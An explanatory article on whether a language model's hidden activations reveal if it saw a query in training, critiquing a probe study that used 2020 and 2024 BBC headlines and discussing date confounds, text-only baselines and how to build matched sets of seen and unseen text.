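# Can a language model tell whether it has seen a query during training, and does its internal state reveal this?

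## What it means to have seen a query, and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Developers train such models on up to trillions of tokens and seldom publish a list of the texts they used, so outsiders have to infer from the model whether a particular text was among them. An author may want to know whether a company used her book, and someone who runs a benchmark may worry that the answers leaked into the training data. More recently, researchers have asked whether the numbers a model computes while processing a query differ between queries it has seen in training and queries it has not. If they do, a system might flag unfamiliar queries before the model invents an answer. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024)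 reported about 80% accuracy at sorting queries this way, using queries that contained news headlines. The meaning of that figure depends on how "seen in training" is defined and how the experimenters chose the two groups of headlines.

In pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of text, usually about once, while an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) after each batch. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set, often for several passes, to fit it to a task or make it follow instructions. The training cut-off is the date when the developers stopped collecting data. A text counts as seen if it was in the training data and as unseen otherwise; "seen" doesn't imply that the model experienced anything. A single pass over an enormous collection leaves a fainter trace of any one text than several passes over a small one,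 which is why Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) treat pretraining data as the harder case in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*.

### Four kinds of exposure

An example query is the invented headline "Lisbon tram drivers end strike after nine days of talks". A model's training data could be related to it in at least four ways.

| Kind of exposure | What the training data contained |
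|---|---|
| The exact text | "Lisbon tram drivers end strike after nine days of talks" |
| A near-copy | "Tram drivers in Lisbon end strike after nine days of talks" |
| The same fact in other words | "Trams are running again in the Portuguese capital, where crews and managers settled their dispute after more than a week at the table." |
| The same entity in another story | "Lisbon tram network to buy fifteen new cars" |

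Suppose the developers' web crawl missed the newspaper that ran the headline but included four other reports of the settlement. The model has then seen the fact but not the exact text. If the strike ended after the training cut-off, the model has seen text about Lisbon's trams but none about the settlement. Ji and colleagues placed each headline after the words "Tell more details about the news:". The full prompt was almost certainly not in any model's training data, however old the headline was, so "seen" can refer only to the headline or the story behind it.

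Even for exact text, "seen" is hard to define. A text usually counts as seen if it shares a long enough n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with something in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this definition in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted those sequences from the training data, and trained again. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments remained in the data, and a model can easily continue some sequences, such as counting, without having seen them. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%, which suggests that the model had seen most of the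 40% as partial matches that the first filter missed.

The overlap is large in ordinary text too, where many of the short word sequences in an unseen document also appear in the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took Wikipedia articles that were not in a well-known public training set and found that, on average, 32.5% of an article's seven-word sequences appeared in that set. For GitHub code, the average was 76.9%.

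The kind of exposure that matters depends on why one asks. For copyright, it is mostly exposure to the exact text and its near-copies. For a leaked secret, it is exposure to the fact, however it is worded. Duan and colleagues give the example of "Product launch in Q2, 2025", where "Q2 2025 release" would do the same damage. Whether a model can answer a question also depends mainly on exposure to the fact, which a test for exact wording could miss.

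Exposure also depends on how often and how recently the model trained on a text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about made-up subjects, such as the government of Mars, into the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and measured the probability it gave to the key phrase of various test sentences. Right after the model trained on a passage, the probability rose most for a sentence copied from it, less for a paraphrase, and least for a sentence that combined several of its facts. The probability then fell as training moved on to other text. Ten identical copies produced a larger rise than ten paraphrases but also faster forgetting, so both ended at a similar level. A text that appeared once, early in training, may therefore count as seen but leave almost nothing to detect.

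### Hidden activations and probes

Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden activation, for every token in a text. The next layer takes these vectors as its input. Llama-2-7B, the model that Ji and colleagues mainly used, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a twelve-token headline yields 384 vectors. Experimenters usually keep only the last token's activation at one chosen layer. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole input.

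A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from hidden activations while the model itself stays fixed. The standard form is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the hidden activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is an offset. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so that p is the estimated probability that the model has seen the text. Training the probe means finding the w and b that best fit a set of texts with known labels. The experimenter must then test the probe on other texts, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training texts can fit almost any labelling, even a random one.

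Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, apply this kind of linear probe to the last token, on the assumption that a model represents seen texts differently from unseen ones. Ji and colleagues use a slightly larger network of three linear layers. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a check on probes in which the experimenter gives the training items random labels and measures how well the probe does. Non-linear probes tend to do well even with random labels, which suggests that some of their accuracy comes from memorising surface patterns rather than from anything in the activations. Belinkov also reports that probes extract a good deal even from models with random weights. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without these comparisons.

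### Tests that use only the model's predictions

A membership test is any procedure for determining whether a given text was in the training data. Researchers call it a membership inference attack because the method comes from privacy research. A probe can be used as a membership test, but it needs access to the model's internal state. The simplest tests need only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

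The loss test uses the model's average loss on the text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers this loss on the training texts, so a low value counts as a sign of exposure. Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of L and ranks texts in the same order. However, some texts are easy to predict, and a good model predicts many of them well even if it has not seen them. Wu and Cao (2025) therefore warn of false alarms in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*. Some variants try to correct for this, for instance by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text or by dividing by the text's compressed size.

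Shi and colleagues proposed Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of the least likely K% of tokens in a text. The idea is that an unseen text tends to contain a few words the model finds very improbable, while a seen text contains fewer. They used K = 20, which worked best in a small trial. Suppose that each of the ten words in the Lisbon headline is one token, and that an unexposed model gives "tram" a probability of 0.01, "talks" 0.02, and every other word 0.5. The average loss is 1.41, and Min-20% Prob, the mean log probability of the two least likely words, is −4.26. If training on the headline raises the probability of both words to 0.1, Min-20% Prob rises to −2.30, but the loss falls only to about 1.02 because it also averages in the eight words whose probabilities did not change.

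### Accuracy, AUC and error rates

Suppose a tester applies the loss test to ten texts, five seen and five unseen, and sorts them by average loss.

| Average loss | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | seen | unseen | seen | seen | unseen | seen | unseen | unseen | seen | unseen |

The tester needs a threshold to get a verdict. If everything below 2.7 counts as seen, the test finds three of the five seen texts, a true positive rate of 60%. It wrongly flags one of the five unseen texts, a false positive rate of 20%. Seven of the ten verdicts are right, so the accuracy is 70%.

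The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random seen text scores higher than a random unseen one. A higher score means "more likely seen", and here a lower loss gives a higher score. The seen text has the lower loss in 17 of the 25 possible pairs of a seen and an unseen text, so the AUC is 17/25 = 0.68. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The third measure is the share of seen texts that the test finds at a false positive rate fixed in advance. If the tester tolerates no false positives, the threshold must be below 2.1, and the true positive rate falls to 20%. Published work often uses a false positive rate of 5% or less, which takes far more than five unseen texts to measure. A low rate matters because false positives can outnumber correct detections when most texts are unseen. If only 100 of 1,000 texts are seen, the 2.7 threshold with the same error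 rates flags 60 seen texts and 180 unseen ones.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that average accuracy can be misleading. A loss test on an image classifier was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership. The test was always right that the 1% with the highest loss were not in the training data, but it could reliably identify hardly any images that were.

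The same authors define the membership test as a game in which a coin flip decides whether the challenge text comes from the training set or is a fresh draw from the same source. If the unseen texts instead come from a different source or a later year, a player can win by spotting that difference. Published scores vary with how the unseen texts are chosen. With old Wikipedia articles as the seen texts and articles on recent events as the unseen ones, Shi and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% Prob and 0.67 for the loss test. Duan and colleagues took both groups of Wikipedia texts from one collection and got 0.517 and 0.516 on a 12-billion-parameter model, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The simple tests are still not strong in more recent work. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives Min-K% Prob an average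 of about 0.62 on 32-token texts in their original wording and 0.58 on paraphrases.

These measures also show that training on near-copies of a text makes the exact text easier to detect, but that a test can fail when the query is itself a near-copy. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model on books into which they had inserted artificial 100-token sequences. A test that compares the model's loss with another model's distinguished sequences repeated ten times word for word from fresh ones with an AUC of 0.90. With one exact copy and nine in which four tokens differed, the AUC was still 0.87, against 0.59 for a single copy alone. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each of a set of seen texts with a random one. The loss test then classified none of them as seen, even at a threshold that classified 10% of ordinary unseen texts as seen. The random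 token is improbable in its context, which is enough to raise the loss.

### Three claims about a successful probe

A probe that sorts seen queries from unseen ones does not by itself show that the model "knows" what it was trained on. Ji and colleagues describe their aim as studying the model's "self-awareness". Three different claims are involved, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Hidden activations differ between the two sets of queries.
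2. They differ because of exposure.
3. The model itself can use the difference, or report it.

The first claim requires only that a probe beat chance on texts outside its training set, by a larger margin than when it is trained on random labels. This standard is easy to meet because activations carry a lot of information about any input. A probe could separate sports headlines from business headlines just as well.

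The second claim is causal, so the ideal evidence compares two models that differ only in whether a given text was in their training data. Carlini and colleagues build their test on that comparison. Without retraining from scratch, an experimenter can take fresh texts, randomly assign half of them to further training, and probe the resulting model, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues do when they train their probe. If pretraining is already over and nobody controlled it, the experimenter needs matched sets of seen and unseen texts that nobody could tell apart from the texts alone. Each design supports conclusions only about the kind of exposure it varied, so an effect of having seen the exact wording does not establish an effect of having seen the fact.

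Neither kind of evidence settles the third claim. Belinkov calls the gap between probe and model a main limitation of the method, since the experimenter trains the probe separately and the model's own output plays no part in the score. He cites experiments in which a probe recovered a property that was useless for the model's task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. To show that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by altering the activation along the direction w that the probe found and checking whether the model's answers change as the claim predicts. To show that the model can report the information, the experimenter has to ask it and compare its self-report, meaning what it says in its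 output about its own training or knowledge, with the truth. This test needs the same matched sets as the probe, because the model may be able to answer correctly from other clues. If a headline mentions a date after the training cut-off, for example, the model can use the date to answer correctly that it never saw the story, without any internal trace of exposure.

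## The experiment with news from 2020 and 2024

The claim that a model's internal state shows whether it has seen a query is best known from an experiment that Ji and colleagues presented in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks. Most of their paper is about whether activations predict that a model will answer with invented content. The test of seen and unseen queries takes up only a few paragraphs, but the abstract lists it first among the findings.

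### The two groups of headlines

Ji and colleagues could not inspect the training data of Llama-2-7B, so they sorted BBC headlines by date. They treated headlines from 2020 as seen and those from 2024, after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, as unseen. They give the period as "Jan. 2020 and 2024", which probably means January of both years. They report a total of about 2,800 items but not the size of each group.

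They name *LatestEval* as the source of the news. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) designed it to address a different problem, which is that models may score well on a reading test because its passages were in their training data. Their solution was to keep building new tests from newly published texts. In the first week of July 2023 they collected 2,150 research papers, 525 articles from the BBC's front page and 951 descriptions of software projects. Their program picked out key sentences, replaced them with placeholders and used templates and GPT-4 to write questions about the missing information.

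To check that the passages were new to existing models, Li and colleagues measured perplexity on five models with up to 30 billion parameters. The LatestEval passages were about as hard to predict as Wikipedia text written after April 2023, or harder. Passages from two older benchmarks were about as easy to predict as Wikipedia text that is common in training data. Li and colleagues left Llama 2 out of their model comparison because its developers had reported using data from July 2023, the month of the test.

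LatestEval is therefore a good source of text that a model has not seen, but it was never meant to supply text that a model has seen, and the 2023 paper describes no news from 2020. The 2020 headlines may come from RealTimeData's *BBC for All Times*, an archive of BBC articles for every month from 2017 to 2022. RealTimeData also hosts a file of 525 BBC articles from the first week of July 2023, which matches the count in LatestEval. It has a larger BBC archive too, with about 160,000 entries, which could have supplied the 2024 news or the news from both years. This is a guess, because Ji and colleagues do not name either archive.

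Ji and colleagues tried to make the two groups comparable, and report that they have similar length distributions and similar "semantic information via sentence embeddings". A sentence embedding is a vector that a separate model computes for a whole sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. This matching should stop a probe from succeeding just because one group has longer headlines or more headlines about sport. But they don't say whether they paired individual headlines or only compared the groups as a whole, or how much difference remained.

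Even closely matched pairs can contain clues to their dates. The invented headlines "Boris Johnson visits flooded towns as prime minister promises aid" and "Rishi Sunak visits flooded towns as prime minister promises aid" have the same length and nearly the same meaning. Anyone who knows that Johnson was prime minister in January 2020 and Sunak in January 2024 can tell which headline is from which year without a language model.

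### From headline to verdict

The experimenters put an instruction to tell more details before each headline, ran the text through Llama-2-7B, and recorded the activation at the last token, before the model had generated any answer. The instruction was the same for both groups, so any difference between their activations must come from the headlines. The activation came from "a specified layer", which neither the main text nor the appendix identifies for this test. A late layer is plausible because later layers worked best in the paper's hallucination experiment.

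The activation then went into this classifier:

H = down(up(x) × SiLU(gate(x)))

Here x is the activation. The functions up and gate are two separate linear layers. Each computes 11,008 weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in x, with its own set of weights. SiLU is a function applied to every output of gate:

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative numbers close to zero. The classifier multiplies each output of the up layer by the corresponding output of SiLU. A third linear layer, down, combines the 11,008 products into the output H, which the classifier uses to label the query as seen or unseen.

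For example, suppose that one of the 11,008 outputs of up is 2. If the matching output of gate is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.86 and the product is 5.7. If the output of gate is −3, SiLU turns it into about −0.14 and the product is −0.28. The gate controls how much the number from up contributes to the classification. This multiplication lets the classifier respond to combinations of features that a logistic regression on the same activation would miss.

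The probe copies the design and dimensions of a component of Llama, which makes it large for a probe. The up and gate layers alone have about 90 million weights, or some 32,000 for every headline in the dataset. A probe of this size could memorise a lot, but its training was short. The appendix gives ten passes over the data in batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00001. Even if all 2,800 headlines had been used for training, that would be only about 220 weight updates.

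Ji and colleagues report neither the random-label check that Belinkov describes nor a linear probe for this test. They did compare the gated classifier with a more ordinary small network on four hallucination tasks, where the gated version was 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate. So the gate may have helped a little with the headlines, but the paper doesn't show whether a linear probe would have separated them nearly as well.

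### The result and its uncertainty

In the results section, the classifier has an F1 score of 80.28% and an accuracy of 80.24%. Ji and colleagues mistakenly give 80.28% as the accuracy in the introduction and conclusion, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

F1 combines two things: the share of the headlines labelled positive that really are positive, and the share of all positive headlines that the classifier finds. It can be written as

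F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct positive verdicts, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of positives that the classifier missed. If this is the F1 for a single group, its closeness to the accuracy means that the classifier got about as many seen headlines right as unseen ones. That would not follow if the authors averaged F1 over both groups, and they don't specify which they did.

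They also don't report how they divided the 2,800 headlines between training and testing. The size of the test set matters because a small one gives a noisy estimate. An approximate 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n independent headlines is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8024 and n = 200, the interval runs from 74.7% to 85.8%. If the figure comes from a single run, the test set can't have had exactly 200 headlines, because the accuracy would then be a multiple of 0.5%. If the test set was a fifth of the data, or 560 headlines, the interval would be 76.9% to 83.5%. Both intervals are far above the 50% that guessing would give on two groups of equal size, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole result.

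The formula is optimistic, however, because news headlines are not independent. A big story produces many headlines within a month. If some of them were in the training set and others in the test set, the probe could learn during training that the story belongs to 2020 and then recognise it in the test set. It might do much worse on headlines from a month it was not trained on, such as June 2020. Ji and colleagues don't report a test on a different month or news outlet.

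The paper also doesn't compare the probe with simpler methods here. For hallucination risk, it compares the probe with perplexity and with asking the model directly, but it reports neither comparison for the seen and unseen headlines. It also lacks a text-only baseline, a classifier given the headlines but not the activations. If such a baseline also reached 80%, the activations would have added nothing to what is already in the text, but the result would be much more interesting if the baseline reached only 55%.

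### What "seen" amounts to here

The unseen label is fairly reliable for the exact headlines and for new events, because Llama 2 was already public when they appeared. It is less reliable for the other content of a 2024 headline, because a news story may continue one from years earlier or repeat older wording. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark built from newly published text, repeats a warning from earlier research that a recent publication date does not by itself make a test set free of training data.

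The "seen" label is an assumption. The exact headline is in the training data only if Meta collected that BBC page, or a copy of it, and didn't filter it out afterwards. Ji and colleagues write only that the model was "likely exposed" to the 2020 news. They acknowledge that texts can't be cleanly divided into seen and unseen without access to the training data, and give this as a reason for moving on to hallucination.

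A date before the training cut-off is also a weak guide to how much text from that time a model was trained on. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the official cut-offs of 13 models with estimates based on perplexity, which differed from the official dates by 2.71 years on average. For RedPajama-7B, whose training data run to June 2023, the estimate was June 2019, before any of the BBC headlines in the seen group appeared. This is a reason not to treat everything older than the cut-off as equally familiar, though it doesn't show that Llama 2 missed the headlines.

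When some headlines are mislabelled, a probe that detects exposure perfectly can score lower than one that detects only a headline's year. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that the model had seen only 60% of the 2020 headlines. The perfect exposure probe would correctly classify the other 40% as unseen, but the experimenters would count those classifications as errors, so its measured accuracy would be 80%. A probe that detected only the year could score 100% on the same data.

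The full prompt was almost certainly new to the model, so a 2020 headline can count as seen only if the training data contained the headline itself, a near-copy or another report of the event. An event that newspapers covered worldwide was very likely in the training data in some form, even if the BBC's own page was not. A local court case might have appeared only on that page. The experiment gives all these cases the same label, so its result can't be attributed to any one kind of exposure.

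### Explanations that remain open

Ji and colleagues favour the explanation that Llama-2-7B processes a query differently if it has seen it. This could apply to the exact headline or to the event behind it. The probe may instead detect unfamiliar entities. A 2024 headline may name a politician or a company that hardly appeared in the training data, and the activations may reflect how rare the name is. That would still be an effect of exposure, and perhaps useful for predicting hallucinations, but it would not show whether the model had seen the particular query. A probe that detects rare names would fail on a new event involving only famous people.

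The probe could also tell the two years' headlines apart for reasons unrelated to whether the model saw them in training. It may have learned which subjects were in the news each year, which is the main reason a date split can mislead. It may also have detected a change in the BBC's headline style, or a difference in how the articles from the two years were collected and cleaned.

The activations might also contain something closer to a date. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) ran names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained linear probes on the last token's activation to predict the time associated with each name. If activations represent time, as the paper concludes, a probe can separate 2020 headlines from 2024 headlines by reading off the period each belongs to.

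*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* derives an implied current year from the verb tenses that models associate with different years. On average, the implied year is within a year of the training cut-off. A model could therefore have some internal marker of whether an event falls before or after the end of its data. Because this marker would come from training as a whole, it would classify an obscure 2020 story as old even if the training data contained no report of it.

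Ji and colleagues see their result as consistent with earlier work in which models distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones "that include future information". That earlier finding fits the explanations based on dates at least as well as the one based on exposure, because a question's content can show that it is about a future event.

The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that the activations differ between these two groups of headlines, but very little evidence of why they differ. It also doesn't test whether Llama-2-7B uses the difference.

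There seems to be no published repeat of the test on a newer model, though one may exist. Ji and colleagues used a second model, Mistral-7B, only in their hallucination experiment, and they list their narrow choice of models as a limitation. A repeat on a model with training data from 2025 could not keep the old labels, because that model may have seen headlines from both years. But if a new probe trained on that model's activations also separated the 2020 headlines from the 2024 ones with about 80% accuracy, it would be hard to argue that the original probe had needed a difference in exposure.

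## How to build matched sets of seen and unseen text

A probe never receives the text of a headline, only numbers that the model computes from it. If the model's weights θ are fixed, the activation a for a text t is a function of that text:

a = f_θ(t)

The probe can therefore predict the label "seen" for one of two reasons. The text may predict the label because seen and unseen texts differ in date, topic or wording. Or training on t may have changed θ in a way that is detectable when the model processes t again. Only the second is a trace of exposure, and a high score is not enough to tell which of them produced it.

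Random assignment rules out the first reason. Suppose an experimenter collects a pool of texts, flips a coin for each one, and trains the model only on those that come up heads. Then, for every text in the pool,

P(seen | t) = 1/2

No date, name or turn of phrase can now predict the label. If training left no trace, the expected AUC of any probe on fresh texts from the pool is 0.5, so an AUC reliably above 0.5 must come from θ. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite extreme, in which every training text begins "The quick, brown fox jumps" and no held-out text does. A classifier with no access to the model could sort these texts almost perfectly, even if the model had retained nothing.

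Outsiders can't randomly choose which texts go into training when a company has already trained the model on undisclosed data. Many instead split texts by date, taking seen texts from before the training cut-off and unseen texts from after it. The exact text of an unseen example was then almost certainly not in the training data. But because the label depends on the date, anything in a text that reveals its date also reveals its label.

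### What a few dated words reveal

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 headlines from January 2020, labelled seen, and 1,000 from January 2024, labelled unseen. The shares below are invented, and no headline contains more than one of the words.

| Word in the headline | Share of 2020 headlines | Share of 2024 headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit | 14% | 1% |
| coronavirus | 10% | 0% |
| Johnson | 9% | 1% |
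| bushfires | 7% | 0% |
| Gaza | 1% | 15% |
| Sunak | 1% | 12% |
| Post Office | 0% | 8% |
| Houthi | 0% | 5% |

A simple rule labels a headline seen if it contains one of the first four words and unseen if it contains one of the last four. Otherwise it guesses. Of the 1,000 headlines from 2020, the rule gets 400 right and 20 wrong, and it guesses on the other 580, of which about 290 come out right. That makes 690 correct, and the figures for 2024 are the same, so eight words give an accuracy of 69%. In general, if a share p of headlines contains a word typical of its own year and a share q contains one typical of the other year, the accuracy is

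1/2 + (p − q)/2

An accuracy of 80% requires a gap of 0.6 between p and q. A classifier with several hundred words to choose from might reach that accuracy by adding weaker clues, such as mentions of footballers, television programmes and prices. It is unknown whether the BBC headlines used by Ji and colleagues contain enough of these clues.

Ji and colleagues matched their two groups on length and on sentence embeddings. Matching averages can still leave groups easy to tell apart. For example, if every headline in one group has ten words, while half of those in the other have five and half have fifteen, both groups average ten words, yet length alone always identifies the group. Matching the whole distribution of lengths would fix that, but the groups could still differ in their words.

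Seen and unseen texts can also have similar embeddings and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two vectors of 100 numbers both have 1 in the first 99 places, but the last number is 1 in one vector and −1 in the other. Their cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two embeddings are, is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. If the last number encodes the year, a classifier can still use it to separate the two groups perfectly.

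LAION-MI, a dataset of image captions built to test image generators, shows the same thing in practice. To match the two sets, its creators trained a classifier to tell seen captions from unseen ones, then kept a subset on which it did poorly on average. However, the unseen captions were machine translations into English, while the seen ones came straight from the web. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found that stray Russian letters and non-breaking spaces appeared mostly in the seen captions. By looking for such short character strings, they identified 8.9% of the seen captions at a false positive rate of 1%. The best membership test with access to an image generator had found 2.5%.

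### What text-only baselines find

Das and colleagues built three kinds of text-only baseline. The first extracts every date in a text and labels the text seen if they all fall before a threshold. The second is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses a text's words but ignores their order. It trains on 80% of the texts and labels the other 20%. The third finds words and short phrases that occur in many seen texts and few unseen ones, then labels a new text seen if it contains any of them. It works best when the tester tolerates hardly any false positives.

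They applied these baselines to eight published datasets and compared the results with the best membership test reported on each. The table gives the AUCs for the datasets where both are available. The text-only figures for WikiMIA and Gutenberg are their results as quoted in *LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Seen texts | Unseen texts | Best membership test | Text-only baseline |
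|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia articles on events, before 2017 | The same, after January 1, 2023 | 0.839 | 0.987 |
| Gutenberg | Books from 1850–1910, online by February 2019 | Books from 1850–1910, put online later | 0.856 | 0.964 |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 | Articles created from August 2023 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
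| Temporal arXiv | Research papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | 0.678 | 0.723 |

Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on the WikiMIA dataset, where dates alone are enough to identify many of the seen texts. At a false positive rate of 5%, checking whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 identifies 52.3% of the seen texts, compared with 43.2% for the best membership test and 94.7% for the bag-of-words classifier. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues trained probes on WikiMIA and reached an AUC of 0.99, which is no better than classifying the texts by their words alone.

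Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently ran a similar check in *SoK*, a review of the field. Their classifier combines 500 shallow decision trees based on how often common words occur. For WikiMIA, the words it relied on most were mainly years such as 2014 and 2023. For BookMIA, they were fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", apparently because contractions are handled differently in the two groups.

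Matching publication dates was not enough to make the two groups in the Gutenberg dataset comparable. Its creators had anticipated the problem and restricted both groups to books published between 1850 and 1910, but the labels depended on when a volunteer uploaded each book to Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. The library had changed the standard text it adds to each file, and the baselines detected the change. When Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last 10% of every book, the baselines still had an AUC of 0.889, partly because the books added later contained fewer old spellings such as "mediæval".

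On the two Temporal datasets, the text-only baseline leads by less than 0.01, which could easily be noise. Even without a lead, a baseline score of 0.75 or 0.80 means that nobody can attribute the membership test's result to exposure, because the baseline would score 0.5 on matched sets. This doesn't prove that the membership test relied on dates. The baseline also has an advantage over simple tests such as the loss test, because it trains on labelled examples and they don't. Probes also train on labels, so the comparison is fair for them, and they can learn the same clues.

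Duan and colleagues showed the effect of dates more directly by changing only the set of unseen Wikipedia articles. On their largest model, the loss test's AUC was 0.516 when the unseen articles came from the same period as the seen ones, and 0.680 when they were created in August 2023 or later. Later articles share fewer word sequences with the training data, so the model would predict them less well even if it had never seen the earlier ones.

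### How filtering can undo a good match

Duan and colleagues also released a benchmark called MIMIR, whose history shows that a sound design can go wrong. It starts from the Pile, a public collection of text divided at random into training and test portions. Several families of open models, including Pythia, trained only on the training portion. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that the two portions match well. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven kinds of text.

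In the random split, many "unseen" texts shared long passages with the training data, so Duan and colleagues made another version with only unseen texts that had at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training data. Membership tests scored much higher on this version, but so did the text-only baseline of Meeus and colleagues.

| Type of text | Best membership test, random split | Best membership test, after filtering | Text-only baseline, random split | Text-only baseline, after filtering |
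|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.497 | 0.580 |
| GitHub code | 0.690 | 0.908 | 0.507 | 0.860 |
| PubMed Central papers | 0.559 | 0.792 | 0.481 | 0.783 |
| arXiv papers | 0.555 | 0.787 | 0.502 | 0.730 |

Filtering out unseen texts that overlap with the training data can make the two groups differ, because the filter isn't applied to the seen texts. Suppose 60% of code files begin with the same standard licence. Its wording appears throughout the training data, so the filter removes most unseen files that contain it but keeps the seen ones. A file with the licence is then more likely to be a seen one. The remaining unseen files are unusual for their kind, and a classifier can identify them from their text without using the language model.

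Duan and colleagues themselves warned that the filter introduces a drift between the groups and said they were not recommending it for benchmarks. Researchers kept using the filtered version anyway, for example in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025). A milder version of MIMIR removes only unseen texts that share more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. The text-only baseline stays close to chance on that version, except on GitHub code, where it reaches 0.679.

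Removing duplicates can cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues consider a rare document that appears twice in a collection. If both copies fall into the training portion, removing duplicates there leaves one. If both fall into the held-out portion, and the experimenter checks that portion only against the training data, both remain. Rare documents then become more common among the unseen texts. It is better to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, but this is impossible once someone has trained the model on a different split.

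### Ways of matching and what they cost

A random held-out split is the cleanest design for ordinary text. It controls for every property of the text, including those nobody has thought of, and takes little effort if the developers set some texts aside before training. The developers of most widely used models have published no such split. Das and colleagues point to DataComp-LM, which drew random subsets from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, filtered them, and trained models on the results. An experimenter using these models has to apply the same filter to the unseen texts. This filtering is harmless, unlike the kind in MIMIR, because it treats seen and unseen texts alike.

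Wang and colleagues build matched sets without a held-out portion. Developers usually shuffle the training texts, so the texts before and after any point in training are random draws from the same collection. The experimenter takes a copy of the model saved partway through training and treats the earlier texts as seen and the later ones as unseen. For the Pythia models, Wang and colleagues used the copy from step 97,000, when training had covered over 95% of the data once. The method requires the developers to have published the data, its exact order and the intermediate copies of the model, which few do.

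In deliberate insertion, the experimenter writes or generates new texts, adds a random half to the training data and holds out the rest. The experimenter also controls how often the model trains on each text, and if the texts are unusual, the training data will contain few near-copies of them. But this requires access to the training data before training starts. The inserted texts are also often artificial, so finding a trace of them may be weak evidence that the model retains traces of ordinary news. Inserting texts during fine-tuning takes far less compute, but it doesn't show how large a trace a single pass in pretraining would leave.

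If a model is already trained and its data is undisclosed, an experimenter can narrow the date gap between seen and unseen text. Meeus and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, an open model with known training data, by comparing arXiv papers from February 2023, just before the cut-off, with papers from March 2023. The AUC of their text-only baseline fell from 0.690 for papers further apart in time to 0.534. The method needs a precise cut-off and a source that publishes a lot every month, so it suits papers and news better than novels. Even a one-month gap leaves clues to the date in the text. Das and colleagues found that March papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", which refers to a conference with a March deadline.

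Official cut-offs can also mislead. If a model's training data includes fewer texts from the last months or years before the cut-off, as perplexity-based estimates suggest for RedPajama-7B, many texts from just before that date may be unseen. The texts from before and after the cut-off would then match well because the model had seen little of either group.

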